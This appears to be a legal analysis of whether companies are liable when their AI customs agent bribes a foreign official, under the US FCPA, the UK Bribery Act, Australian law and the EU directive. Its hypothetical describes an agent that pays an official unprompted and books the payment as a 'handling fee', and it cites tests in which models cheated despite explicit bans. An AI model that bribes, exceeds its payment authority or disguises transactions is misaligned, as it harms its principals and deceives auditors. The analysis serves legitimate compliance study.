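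It may also matter that many business AI agents, unlike Comet, run on the builder's servers. In a comment below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman says he thinks the ruling invites courts to examine exactly what an AI agent's provider does, and that a provider who does enough will become the legally relevant actor. He notes that nobody yet knows how much is enough. If the builder's server sent the bank the payment order, the importer might try to use this argument against the builder, though the importer chose the goal and connected the account.

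The main objection to the tool theory is that using a tool doesn't mean intending everything it does. If a company's parked van rolls downhill into a shop because the handbrake failed, the company may have to pay for the damage, but it has not damaged the shop on purpose. For a crime with no mental element, such as selling adulterated food under US federal law, the act would be enough. FCPA bribery requires corrupt intent, so under the tool theory a human at the importer must have had that intent. California's rule against blaming an AI system's autonomy doesn't supply it.

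A legislature could fill this gap. Australia's federal criminal code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Under a rule like that, an importer that rewarded low duty bills and never asked how its AI agent achieved them would face a greater risk of liability. US federal law has no general equivalent.

### Regulators that don't need to prove intent

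Companies have less room to argue lack of intent under consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant to deceive. If an AI agent tells customers that a product is in stock when it isn't, the company has misled them whatever its managers intended.

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, saw no need for new laws yet when he spoke at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson criticised human-sounding language about AI agents as an attempt to protect companies from liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions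 they granted and which limits applied.

Ferguson's comparison fits cases where a manager tells the tool to pay. It is less convincing when the tool does something nobody asked for. That weakness may not matter in consumer protection, where the regulator can look at the effect on customers. But the FTC doesn't enforce the FCPA, and bribing a foreign customs officer doesn't deceive consumers.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, drew a similar distinction in Senate testimony the following week. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agreed that AI agents do not act independently of their creators, but said that the hacking laws are poorly suited to them, partly because those laws require a person to access a computer intentionally. The FCPA's bribery provisions have the same weakness, even in civil cases.

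British regulators are also applying existing law to AI agents. On 30 October 2026 the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which coordinates their work. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how current law and regulation apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). The statement is evidence of how British regulators think about AI agents in general, but it has little direct bearing on bribery, because the importer's customs agent is a business tool rather than a personal agent and the Serious Fraud Office, Britain's main prosecutor of foreign bribery, was not among the four.

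### The importer's guilt in each version

The table applies respondeat superior to the four versions of the example. The role and benefit requirements are easily met in all four, so the result depends on whether someone committed a crime that a court can attribute to the importer.

| Version | Whose crime could count as the importer's | Probable result under the FCPA's bribery provisions |
|---|---|---|
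| Instructed | The manager's | Guilty |
| Ignored warnings | The manager's, if switching off the alerts amounted to corruptly authorising more bribes | Uncertain |
| Unprompted | Nobody's | Not guilty |
| Broker | The broker's, or that of a manager who saw through the invoice | Guilty if the broker was the importer's legal agent or a manager knowingly approved the bribe |

These results assume that prosecutors can also link the lower duty to obtaining or retaining business, as *Kay* requires.

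If the agent was instructed to pay, the importer can be guilty even if the manager escapes conviction because they honestly believed the payment was legal. The wilfulness requirement protects only individuals.

Having a subsidiary run the AI agent wouldn't protect the importer much if a manager at the subsidiary ordered the bribe. A subsidiary's crime can count as the parent's if the subsidiary is the parent's legal agent. Bruce and Simeone explain that US authorities look at whether the parent controls the subsidiary, including by knowing about or directing what it does. If the AI agent paid the bribe unprompted, the subsidiary would have committed no crime for which the parent could be liable.

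Suppose the importer had also written "never pay a public official" into the AI agent's standing instructions. Under *Hilton*, that instruction would not be a defence in the instructed or broker case. In the unprompted case, the importer probably isn't guilty anyway, so it wouldn't change the verdict. It could still matter as evidence in the ignored-warnings case, where a jury has to decide what the manager wanted, and it might stop the agent from paying at all. But respondeat superior gives the importer little legal reason to write it.

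## The offence of failing to prevent bribery

British law seems to give the importer a much stronger reason to control its AI agent. Section 7 of the Bribery Act makes a company guilty if somebody who works for it pays a bribe for its benefit, whether or not the company knew. The company's only defence is to prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

### How section 7 works

Prosecutors have to prove three things beyond reasonable doubt:

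1. The company was formed in the UK or carries on at least part of its business there.
2. A person associated with the company bribed someone.
3. That person intended to obtain or retain business, or an advantage in the conduct of business, for the company.

The company then has to prove that its procedures were adequate, but only on the balance of probabilities, according to HFW's *SFO refreshes compliance programme evaluation standards*.

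The offence exists because large companies were hard to convict. Under the older identification doctrine, a company committed a crime only if somebody at the top had the guilty mind, and the directors of a large company rarely handle bribes themselves. Under section 7, prosecutors don't have to show that the company intended or knew anything. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The corporate criminal liability options paper* describes the section as a notable exception to a regime that produced very few successful prosecutions of large companies for serious economic crime.

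Because the importer does business in Britain, section 7 applies to it wherever the bribe takes place, even if the shipment never passed through the country. The payer needs no link with Britain either, because section 7(3) removes the requirement of a close connection that section 6 normally imposes on someone who bribes abroad.

### Whether an AI agent can be an associated person

Section 8 of the Bribery Act defines an associated person as "a person who performs services for or on behalf of" the company. The importer's AI agent clearly performs services, since it files customs papers, corresponds with the port and pays fees. A prosecutor could add that the definition is loose, because the capacity in which someone performs the services does not matter and a court must consider all the relevant circumstances, not merely the formal relationship. English courts also sometimes apply old statutes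 to inventions their drafters never imagined.

But the definition still begins with "a person". The examples in section 8 are an employee, an agent and a subsidiary, all of which are people or companies. The provision about capacity widens the range of jobs an associated person can do without changing what counts as a person. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler* that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law because it was not a person. A court would probably be even less willing to read "person" to include an AI system in a criminal statute.

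The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) also offers no support for a prosecutor arguing that software can be an associate. The Commission recommends law reform in England and Wales, and section 7 came out of one of its reports. The paper warns of "liability gaps" in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does, because AI systems aren't legal persons. It mentions section 7 only in an endnote, as an example of a company being liable when "an associated natural person" commits an offence. That phrase is slightly too narrow, because a subsidiary can also be an associate, and the paper doesn't discuss whether software could be one.

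This obstacle may be avoidable. If the builder runs the customs agent on its own servers and sells the importer a customs-clearing service, the builder performs services for the importer and is arguably an associated person. A builder that only licenses software for the importer to run is less likely to qualify. The importer's own manager is certainly an associated person, since the Act presumes that employees are associated unless the company shows otherwise. A company that deploys an AI agent will usually have an associated person connected with the agent's work, but prosecutors must also show that this person committed bribery.

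### Whether the payment counts as a bribe

Under section 7(3), an associated person bribes someone "if, and only if" the associated person "is, or would be, guilty" of an offence under section 1 or section 6. Section 1 requires the payer to intend to bring about or reward improper conduct, or to know or believe that accepting the payment would itself be improper. Section 6 also requires intent. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove the company's intent under section 7, but they still have to prove the payer's state of mind, a requirement that is easy to overlook when every payer is human.

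In the unprompted case, the payer was software and nobody at the importer or builder wanted the officer influenced. On a natural reading of section 7, the $8,000 payment was not a bribe, so the importer is not guilty and doesn't have to show what its procedures were. An importer that gave its AI agent an unlimited payment tool and never looked at the logs would be acquitted on the same ground as one that checked every payment. If a human clerk had paid the officer, both importers would have had to defend their procedures in court.

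The best argument for the prosecution relies on the words "would be". A court could read them to mean that it should consider whether the AI agent would be convicted if it were tried. The agent offered money to change the officer's decision and reduce the importer's duty, which looks like the intention that section 6 describes. The objection that an AI agent can't be blamed also has less force here, because section 7 doesn't punish the payer, whose guilt is only a condition for convicting the company.

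This argument is better than any available to US prosecutors, but it probably fails. After "would be guilty", the Act adds in brackets "whether or not A has been prosecuted", which suggests that Parliament was thinking of payers who had never stood trial, perhaps because they had fled or were giving evidence. Parliament also expressly told courts to ignore one legal requirement, the payer's connection with the UK, but did not tell them to ignore the requirement that the payer be a person. The Law Commission's paper, discussing offences that require a mental element, likewise treats the necessary knowledge as the relevant human's and not the AI system's.

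The Law Commission gives the example of an investment firm that lets an AI system write to investors without a human checking the messages. The system learns that false statements persuade more of them to sign up. The firm could be guilty of making misleading statements if it was reckless about whether they were true, although the Law Commission thinks this might be hard to prove. Recklessness isn't enough for bribery under section 6, so the firm would be less likely to be convicted if its AI system had bribed an official instead.

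The paper makes no proposals for reform, and it notes that a liability gap isn't necessarily a defect, since the law leaves plenty of harm unpunished. It also discusses giving some AI systems legal personality. That would presumably make the importer's agent "a person" under section 8, but a court would still have to decide whether the agent could intend anything. The Commission also worries that companies could use such systems to avoid liability themselves. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, prefers an offence based on the harm an AI system causes, partly so that prosecutors wouldn't have to show that software's conduct meets the elements of a crime written for humans.

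### When a human is involved

The broker case fits section 7 easily. The broker is a person and performed a service for the importer by clearing its goods. The broker knew that the $8,000 was for the officer and paid it to get the lower duty. The importer can be liable even if nobody there knew about the bribe or had heard of the broker. Its best argument in the US, that it did not control the broker, is much weaker in Britain, because the test is whether the broker performed services for the importer. The fact that software hired the broker does not help the importer either, and its only real defence is that it had procedures to prevent bribery.

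In the case where the manager instructed the AI agent to pay, the manager intended to influence the officer and used software to do it. The manager is the associated person who bribed, so section 7 applies.

The case of a manager who ignored warnings is harder. A manager who switched off the alerts so that the agent could keep paying officers might have the necessary intention. A manager who only suspected bribes and preferred not to know probably would not, because section 6 has no clause that treats awareness of a high probability of bribery as intent. A jury could still infer intent if the manager foresaw further bribes.

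Commentary on the related offence of failing to prevent fraud, which came into force in September 2025, also concentrates on humans who approve an AI system's work. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) gives the example of a finance director who approves an AI-written announcement that a contract has been signed, knowing that it hasn't, and plans to blame the software if anyone complains. WilmerHale considers the origin of the error largely irrelevant, because prosecutors would examine what the director knew when approving the text. An employee who understands that AI makes mistakes and approves a statement without checking it may even look dishonest.

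This reasoning applies only partly to bribery. A person can commit fraud by making a statement they know *might* be untrue, provided they are dishonest and mean to gain by it. Suppose the importer's manager approves a batch of 40 payments unread, aware that AI agents occasionally pay bribes. If one of the payments is a bribe, the manager knew this was possible but did not intend to influence any officer. Human approval therefore exposes a company to fraud charges more readily than to bribery charges.

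WilmerHale also observe that companies that settle tend to accept that the underlying offence took place, whereas a jury would test each element of it at trial. An importer whose AI agent paid a bribe unprompted might therefore settle a case it could have won.

### Adequate procedures and the Skansen case

The Act does not define "adequate procedures". The government published guidance in March 2011, which Stevens & Bolton's *The Bribery Act 2010* describes as non-binding and not one-size-fits-all. The guidance sets out six principles: proportionate procedures, top management commitment, risk assessment, due diligence, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. Procedures are proportionate if they match the company's bribery risks and the nature, scale and complexity of its business. According to the guidance, as quoted by the law firm Willkie, they should also be "clear,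 practical, accessible, effectively implemented and enforced".

Juries have rarely had to apply these principles. The first contested prosecution under section 7 was *R v Skansen Interiors* in 2018. CMS's *The jury is out on compliance in the first test* reports that Skansen refurbished offices and had about 30 staff, who all worked in one room. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6 million from a property company. Skansen's managing director had bribed a project manager there, and prosecutors said the project manager had passed Skansen inside information during the bidding.

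Skansen paid the project manager £10,000 in two instalments. The money went to a separate company that had never worked for Skansen, and Skansen's management board approved the invoices, according to Freeths' *Inadequacy of adequate procedures under Bribery Act* (2018). A third payment, of £29,000, was due when a new chief executive arrived in 2014, became suspicious, and the payment was never made. Travers Smith's *Bribery Update* describes the internal investigation, new anti-bribery policy, dismissal of the managing director and report to the authorities that followed.

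The individuals pleaded guilty, and prosecutors also charged Skansen, although the company had reported itself and had been dormant since 2014. Skansen argued that a firm of its size did not need elaborate procedures. The jury convicted it on 21 February 2018.

Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that the case is a precedent for anything. They have a point, since a jury doesn't give reasons and its verdict doesn't bind other courts, but the facts are still instructive. At Skansen, the board had to approve invoices, but this check did not catch an invoice for services that nobody had provided. The new policy came too late, because the defence depends on the procedures that a company had when the bribe took place. Similarly, an importer that restricts its AI agent's payment tool after an incident may get credit from prosecutors, but the restriction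 would not give it a defence.

Later cases show a similar weakness. A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance* finds that in all the Serious Fraud Office's corporate prosecutions and settlements for failing to prevent bribery, the companies had some procedures, but people sidestepped them or nobody enforced them. The office's updated guidance of November 2025 covers how it evaluates compliance programmes, including when a company relies on this defence.

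### What would be adequate when AI agents make the payments

Strictly, the defence concerns procedures to stop *associated persons* from bribing. In the broker case, a court would therefore examine what the importer did about corrupt brokers. The importer's controls on the AI agent would matter because the agent chose the broker and paid the invoice. The 2011 guidance doesn't deal with AI agents, but its principles are general enough to apply. The measures in the table are suggestions, and no court has ruled on them.

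| Principle | What the importer could do |
|---|---|
| Proportionate procedures | Cap what the agent can pay without approval, with a lower cap at ports where officers often ask for money |
| Top-level commitment | Have a named director decide which payments AI agents may make |
| Risk assessment | Test the agent with simulated officers and brokers who want bribes, and repeat the tests when the model changes |
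| Due diligence | Let the agent hire only brokers that a human has vetted |
| Communication and training | Put a ban on bribes in the agent's instructions and in brokers' contracts, and teach staff who approve payments how the agent can fail |
| Monitoring and review | Keep the logs and approval records, sample them, and make somebody responsible for acting on alerts |

Several of these resemble WilmerHale's advice on AI and fraud. The firm recommends an accountable senior manager for higher-risk uses, tests against realistic failures at deployment and afterwards, and enough records to reconstruct how a statement came about. It also recommends supplier contracts that entitle the company to audit the system and to receive information about its limitations. The importer could, for example, ask the builder whether the developer had tested the model for bribery. If it never asked, it would find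 it difficult to claim later that it had assessed the risk.

A ban in the agent's standing instructions would not be enough by itself. Explicit prohibitions did not reliably stop the models Köbis and colleagues tested from cheating, and a ban addressed to the agent would not stop a broker from hiding a bribe in an ordinary-looking fee. Limits in the payment tool are more reliable because they apply whatever the agent decides. If the staff handbook requires two signatures for a broker's invoice and the agent's payment tool requires none, the importer has the kind of unenforced procedure that the Serious Fraud Office keeps finding.

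Human review is harder to judge. With 500 shipments a year, the importer receives about two broker invoices per working day, so someone could read them all. The broker's $9,500 invoice was more than six times the usual $1,500, and a reviewer who compared it with earlier ones would have stopped it. But a broker who expected that check could recover the $8,000 by adding $200 to each of the next 40 invoices. Only vetting the broker or watching for a gradual rise in fees would be likely to catch that. A company with 500,000 invoices could not read them all carefully, and if it tried, approval would probably become what WilmerHale call a "passive formality". It would do better to have people review only the few thousand most unusual invoices.

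Adequate procedures can't mean perfect ones, because the defence only comes up when a bribe has got through. Nobody knows how many bribes procedures can let through and still be adequate. Companies don't normally measure how often their human staff pay bribes, so courts have not had to consider the question in numbers. An importer could test its AI agent on 1,000 simulated invoices and find that it approves 5% of the suspicious ones for payment. If a cheap extra check would have cut that to 1% and the importer decided not to add it, the test report would be awkward evidence against the importer. It would still be in a better position than an importer that had never tested its agent, which could not show that it had thought about the risk.

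A company's headcount is also a poor guide to what is proportionate. Skansen's argument about its 30 staff failed. An importer that replaces 50 clerks with an AI agent has fewer employees but still deals with the same number of customs officers.

### Crimes by senior managers

Britain has also made it easier to convict a company of bribery itself, rather than of failing to prevent it. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, if a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company commits it too. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) confirms that the section came into force on 29 June. The section replaces a 2023 rule that covered only listed economic crimes. Bribery was already on that list, so the change matters more for other offences.

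A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the company's activities. Reed Smith explain that this depends on the person's actual influence, not their job title. Automation could therefore turn fairly junior people into senior managers. If 50 clerks clear the importer's goods, someone who supervises ten of them probably isn't a senior manager. But if one manager and an AI agent clear all the goods, that manager may be running a substantial part of the business.

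If the manager in the instructed case qualifies, the importer could be guilty of bribery under section 6, and it would have no procedures defence. But a foreign company is not liable under section 250 if everything happened outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. The importer would probably not be liable under that section if a manager in Houston told the agent to pay an officer in another country, but it might be if the manager sent the same instruction from London. Section 7 has no such limit, so it remains the greater risk for the importer.

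Section 250 doesn't help prosecutors in the unprompted case, because they must prove the whole offence, including the mental element, against the senior manager. An AI agent may make more decisions about customs than anyone on the board, but Slabe writes that an AI is "not an employee, much less a senior manager".

### Australia and the European Union

Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, which closely follows the British model, took effect on 8 September 2024. A company is liable if an associate bribes a foreign official for the company's profit or gain. Associates include officers, employees, agents, contractors and others who perform services for the company. A&O Shearman's *Combatting foreign bribery* explains that this is an absolute liability offence, so the company can be liable without knowledge or intent, and adequate procedures are its only defence once the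 bribe is proved. The maximum fine is the greatest of 100,000 penalty units (A$31.3 million when the firm wrote), three times the benefit and 10% of annual turnover. The government issued its final guidance on adequate procedures on 28 August 2024, according to the law firm Ashurst.

Liability is absolute only on the company's side of the offence. The associate must have committed foreign bribery, and the Australian definition of that crime begins with "a person" and requires an intention to influence an official. The importer's answer to an unprompted payment would therefore be much the same in Australia as in Britain, as would its difficulty over the broker.

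The EU has chosen a different test. Its anti-corruption directive (2026/1021) entered into force on 1 June 2026, and member states have until 1 June 2028 to put most of it into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It does not bind Denmark. *EU Directive Recalibrates States Anti Corruption Landscape* (Humphrey, Boltz and Schach, 2026) explains that a company must be liable if a person in a leading position commits an offence for its benefit, or if inadequate supervision by such a person enables someone under their authority to commit such an offence.

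The supervision ground requires both a failure of supervision and an offence by the person who should have been supervised. Giving software an unrestricted payment tool and never checking what it pays is a fairly clear failure of supervision, but in the unprompted case there is no such person. The EU rule may also be narrower than the British one in the broker case, because an outside broker performs services for the importer but is not obviously under the authority of its managers. But good procedures help a company less under the EU rule. Morrison Foerster's *EU Adopts Bloc-Wide Anti-Corruption Directive* lists effective compliance measures as a mitigating factor, which may reduce a penalty but does not prevent a conviction.

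The directive sets a minimum, so national parliaments can go further in their own laws. To cover the unprompted case, a parliament could make a company liable when poor supervision allows an AI system to make a payment that would have been a bribe if an employee had made it.

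## False records and weak payment controls

Under existing US law, the authorities may have an accounting case against the importer even if nobody intended a bribe. Besides banning bribes, the FCPA requires listed companies to keep accurate books and control their payments. A company can break these accounting provisions without corrupt intent. According to Gibson Dunn, prosecutors and regulators often use them when they can't prove bribery, or as a compromise in settlement talks.

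### The two duties

The provisions are in section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which the Federal Reserve reprints in its regulatory handbook. The first duty is to keep books, records and accounts that "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect" what the company does with its assets. The second is to maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

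1. Transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization".
2. The company records transactions well enough to prepare its financial statements and keep track of its assets.
3. Nobody gets access to assets without management's authorisation.
4. The company compares its records with its actual assets from time to time and acts on any differences.

"Reasonable" means whatever would satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs. The U.S. Department of Justice and SEC note that Congress expected this standard to take the cost of compliance into account. The rule on books has no minimum amount, so a false $8,000 entry can break the law even at a company with billions in revenue.

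Neither duty has an intent or knowledge requirement, so the SEC can bring a civil case over false books or poor controls regardless of what anyone at the company intended. A violation is a crime only if someone knowingly falsified a record, or knowingly circumvented or failed to implement the controls, and did so wilfully. Prosecutors have six years to charge an accounting crime, compared with five for bribery.

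### Booking the bribe as a "handling fee"

Suppose that in the unprompted case the AI agent enters the $8,000 in the importer's ledger as a "handling fee". To show a breach of the first duty, the SEC must prove that the importer is an issuer, that the entry is part of its books, and that the entry doesn't fairly reflect the payment. The first two are easy to prove, and the third is not much harder, because the officer did no handling and the money bought a false classification. The U.S. Department of Justice and SEC list labels that companies have used to disguise bribes, including consulting fees, petty cash withdrawals and "customs intervention" payments. They say it is never appropriate to mischaracterise a transaction, however little detail the law requires.

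The SEC has to show what the payment was for, but it doesn't have to prove that the payment was legally a bribe. It can show the purpose from the agent's messages to the officer. The gap argument, that nobody committed bribery because nobody had corrupt intent, therefore does little to help the importer here. The importer itself has the duty to keep accurate records, so it doesn't matter that software wrote the entry.

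If the agent had written "payment to customs officer for lower duty rate", the entry would have been accurate and the importer would have met the first duty, to keep accurate records, because that provision only forbids disguising the payment. But the importer's accountants would have a good chance of noticing the bribe from an accurate entry, and anyone who read it and did nothing would face liability for the next bribe.

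The second duty is harder for the SEC to enforce. One bad payment doesn't prove that the controls were inadequate, because controls only have to provide reasonable assurance. The SEC would have to examine the importer's control system, which may look poor. Companies normally have one person make payments and another record them, so that neither can easily hide a theft. The U.S. Department of Justice and SEC include this separation among ordinary control activities. An AI agent that both pays the officer and writes the ledger entry removes that check.

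Comparing the ledger with the bank account wouldn't reveal the bribe either, because both show an $8,000 payment, but checking the payee against a list of approved suppliers would. A company with 500 shipments a year could run this check at little cost, and a prudent official would probably want it in place before letting software send $8,000 to an unfamiliar payee.

No one has committed an accounting crime in the unprompted case, because no person knew about the false entry and the Exchange Act's definition of "person" doesn't mention software. Any liability for the importer would therefore be civil.

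A manager may still face a civil claim for carelessness. In 2011 the SEC brought proceedings against the general manager of an American valve maker's Chinese subsidiary, who had approved improper payments that the subsidiary recorded as sales commissions. It ordered him not to cause further violations, on the basis that he knew *or should have known* that the records were wrong. A manager at the importer who approves the agent's payments and ledger entries without reading them might be in a similar position.

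### When a manager is involved

The accounting provisions may matter most in the ignored-warnings case, where corrupt intent is hard to prove. For an accounting crime, prosecutors could argue that the alerts were part of the importer's controls and that the manager knowingly circumvented those controls by switching the alerts off. They wouldn't have to prove what the manager hoped the officer would do.

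The manager's best argument would be that changing a control is different from evading it. A manager who had authority over the alerts, turned them off because nearly all were false alarms, and told the finance department has changed the system, perhaps unwisely. A manager who lacked that authority, or who hid the change from the auditors, looks much more like someone evading the control. Prosecutors would also have to prove wilfulness, so an honest belief that the change was allowed would help the manager.

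When a manager orders the bribe, liability for the false record depends partly on who chose the label. A manager who tells the agent to pay the officer and call it a handling fee has knowingly falsified a record, or at least caused its falsification. If the manager ordered only the payment and the agent invented the label, knowing falsification is harder to prove. The SEC could still use Rule 13b2-1, which doesn't contain the word "knowingly" and bars any person from "directly or indirectly" falsifying a company's books or causing their falsification.

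### Two settlements without bribery charges from the SEC

The closest real case to the invented example concerns Helmerich & Payne, an Oklahoma oil-drilling company. The SEC (2009) found that from 2003 to 2008 its books did not properly record payments to customs officials by two subsidiaries in Argentina and Venezuela. Foley & Lardner explain that some of the Argentine payments sped up imports and others let in materials that Argentine law prohibited. Most of them went through customs brokers, who invoiced for "additional assessments", "extra costs" or "extraordinary expenses".

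Helmerich & Payne paid about $185,673 and avoided about $320,604 in customs-related costs, according to A&O Shearman. The SEC charged it only under the books-and-records and internal-controls provisions, and it paid the SEC $375,681, about $55,000 more than it had saved. The Department of Justice announced a separate agreement over the bribery allegations in *Helmerich & Payne Agrees to Pay $1 Million Penalty*.

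The Helmerich & Payne case is a useful guide to the broker version of the example because it also involved brokers' invoices. The importer's ledger might repeat the broker's phrase "special handling", and copying a false invoice produces a false record. The importer could reply that companies can't investigate every line of every bill, so its entry was as accurate as a prudent official would expect. That would be a good defence for an extra $200 but a poor one for a fee six times the usual amount. Helmerich & Payne settled, so no court considered how far a company may rely on what its suppliers write.

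The second settlement shows how the provisions can apply to a parent company when its subsidiary pays bribes. The Indian subsidiary of Moog, a New York manufacturer of motion control systems, bribed officials to win public tenders (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Announces $1.7 Million Settlement Against Moog, Inc*, 2024). The Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse reports that Moog's books recorded the payments as legitimate business expenses and that the scheme earned Moog about $504,926. Moog gave up that profit, plus $78,889 in interest, and paid a $1.1 million penalty, for a total of $1,683,815. The SEC (2024) based its order on the accounting provisions alone, and Moog neither admitted nor denied the findings.

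The SEC didn't have to show that anyone at Moog's headquarters took part in the bribery, because a listed company's books include those of the subsidiaries it consolidates. If the importer moved its AI agent to a wholly owned foreign subsidiary, it would still be responsible for the $8,000 entry. Its duty on controls would be reduced to a good-faith effort to use its influence only if it held 50% or less of the votes in the foreign company.

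The two settlements also suggest what the importer might pay. If it were treated like Helmerich & Payne, it would give up the $60,000 it saved in duty, plus interest. A penalty in the same proportion to profit as Moog's would add roughly $130,000. The importer could no longer avoid an order to give up profits by arguing that its investors lost nothing because the bribe left the company $52,000 better off. In *Sripetch v. SEC*, the Supreme Court held unanimously in June that the SEC doesn't have to prove that investors lost money, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026).

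However, the SEC would be unlikely to bring a case over one $8,000 entry. The U.S. Department of Justice and SEC say they usually act on large bribes or on many small ones that form a pattern. An AI agent could produce such a pattern quickly. The developer's tests imply about ten bribes a year, or about $80,000 in false entries, so after three years the total would exceed everything Helmerich & Payne paid.

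A breach can also cost a company little. In April 2026 the electronics manufacturer Key Tronic settled accounting charges unrelated to bribery without paying a penalty or giving up any profits, according to *SEC's Recent Public Company Settlement Provides Guidance for Corporate Resolutions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The SEC announced no FCPA settlements in 2025 and has promised a more measured approach to books-and-records violations, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026).

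### Whether a standing permission authorises the bribe

Suppose the importer let the AI agent spend up to $10,000 per shipment without asking anyone. The importer could also argue that management had authorised the $8,000 payment in advance, because the law accepts "general" authorisation.

This argument works well for routine fees, because no large company could have a manager approve every port charge. Whether it works for a bribe depends on what the permission covers. If the agent may pay "duties and brokers' fees", a bribe is outside the permission, and the question is whether the importer had reasonable assurance that the agent would stay within it. A $10,000 cap doesn't provide that assurance, because it limits the amount of a payment but not its purpose.

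If the agent may make "any payment needed to clear the goods", that permission arguably covers the bribe. Read literally, the law would never treat a payment as unauthorised if the importer had authorised everything, so the most careless companies would find it easiest to obey. A court would probably avoid this result by asking whether a prudent official would have given software such a wide permission.

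The prosecution of Roger Ng somewhat supports a stricter reading. Ng ran Goldman Sachs's business in Malaysia when the bank arranged bond sales that raised $6.5 billion for 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund. He and his co-conspirators diverted part of the money for bribes and kickbacks, and hid the financier Jho Low's involvement from Goldman's compliance staff. In 2022 a Brooklyn jury convicted Ng of conspiring to bribe officials, launder money and circumvent Goldman's accounting controls. JD Supra reports that no jury had considered a charge of circumventing accounting controls before.

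Goldman had approved the bond deals based on false information. Judge Margo Brodie upheld the verdict, ruling that bypassing management's "informed authorization" can violate the statute. On that view, managers who did not know that the agent might pay officials did not authorise it to do so.

The comparison isn't exact, because Ng deceived his employer, whereas the importer's managers may not have asked what the agent might do. Better information wouldn't necessarily help the importer. If its managers had read about the two bribes in the developer's 100 tests before they set the $10,000 limit, their permission would have been more informed, but accepting the risk of a bribe is not the same as approving one. Knowing about the test results would also make it harder for them to claim reasonable assurance.

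The Second Circuit affirmed Ng's conviction in *United States v. Ng Chong Hwa* (2025), but he had not challenged the sufficiency of the evidence. His main arguments were about other issues, such as a recording that the trial judge had excluded. Brodie's reading is therefore still that of a single trial judge.

### Which controls count as accounting controls

Another trial judge in New York has read the provision more narrowly. The SEC accused the software company SolarWinds of violating it through weak cybersecurity, but on 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed that claim, along with most of the rest of the case. Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024) describes this as the first chance for a federal court to assess the SEC's attempt to extend the provision beyond financial accounting. The SEC had used a similarly broad theory against the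 printing company R.R. Donnelley, but that case settled for $2.125 million, so no court ruled on the theory.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2017) had already argued for a narrow reading, noting that the statute refers to "internal *accounting* controls" and that Congress took its list of objectives from the accounting profession's literature. Brodie rejected a similar argument in Ng's case, reasoning that the objectives about authorising transactions and access to assets go beyond accurate reporting and require a company to be adequately controlled.

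The disagreement matters less for payment controls than for other safeguards on an AI agent. Requiring approval for new payees, capping payments and having someone other than the agent check the ledger are accounting controls on almost any view, because they determine which transactions take place and how the company records them. Testing whether the model pays bribes, or protecting it from manipulative messages, is closer to the cybersecurity in *SolarWinds*. After that ruling, an importer with sound payment controls would have a good defence even if it did no such testing, while one that tested the model thoroughly but gave it an unrestricted bank account might not.

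### Builders, developers and brokers

The two duties apply only to issuers, so a privately owned builder or developer normally has neither. A listed developer must keep accurate books of its own, but the $8,000 never passes through those books.

A company that is not an issuer can still be liable for its part in an issuer's false records. The U.S. Department of Justice and SEC describe charges against the US subsidiary of a Swiss freight forwarder, which was not an issuer but had disguised bribes in the invoices it sent to listed customers. Prosecutors charged it with conspiring in and aiding those customers' books-and-records violations. The corrupt broker in the example also disguises a bribe in an invoice when it bills the importer for "special handling".

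A builder normally knows nothing about a particular payment, so it would be hard to accuse it of aiding the importer's false entry. The builder might face more legal risk if its scaffold recorded every unexplained charge as "handling fees" by default. The SEC could then argue that the builder should have known its product would misdescribe payments, and so caused the importer's false books.

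## What a compliance programme earns and what it must cover

A compliance programme is a company's policies, controls, training and checks for preventing and detecting crime. Good payment controls help a listed company meet its accounting duties, but even an excellent programme is no defence to a US bribery charge, because US federal law has no equivalent of Britain's adequate procedures defence. If a court can attribute a bribe to the importer, the importer is guilty.

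A programme can still save a guilty company a lot of money, because it affects whether prosecutors bring charges, what settlement they offer and how large the fine is. The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, part of the department's manual for prosecutors, cites *Hilton* and several similar rulings to explain why a programme does not excuse the company. The Ninth Circuit qualified that rule slightly in *United States v. Beusch* (1979), saying that a jury may consider a company's instructions when deciding whether an employee acted for the company's benefit. That wouldn't help the importer much, since the bribe left it $52,000 better off.

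### Whether prosecutors bring a case

Prosecutors first decide whether the bribe is worth investigating. Under the Justice Department's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025), every new FCPA investigation needs approval from the head of the Criminal Division or someone more senior. Prosecutors must look for misconduct by individuals and not "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". They should concentrate on cases with substantial bribes, sophisticated concealment, fraud or obstruction of justice. They should also consider whether a foreign authority is willing and able to take the case instead.

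These factors do not include a compliance programme, although prosecutors must also follow the department's general policies. An $8,000 bribe to a customs officer would be a low priority unless it was part of a pattern. A false label such as "handling fee" would look like concealment if a manager had chosen it, but much less so if the AI agent had. If nobody prompted the bribe, prosecutors have no individual to focus on, and the importer is unlikely to face a bribery investigation whether its programme is good or bad.

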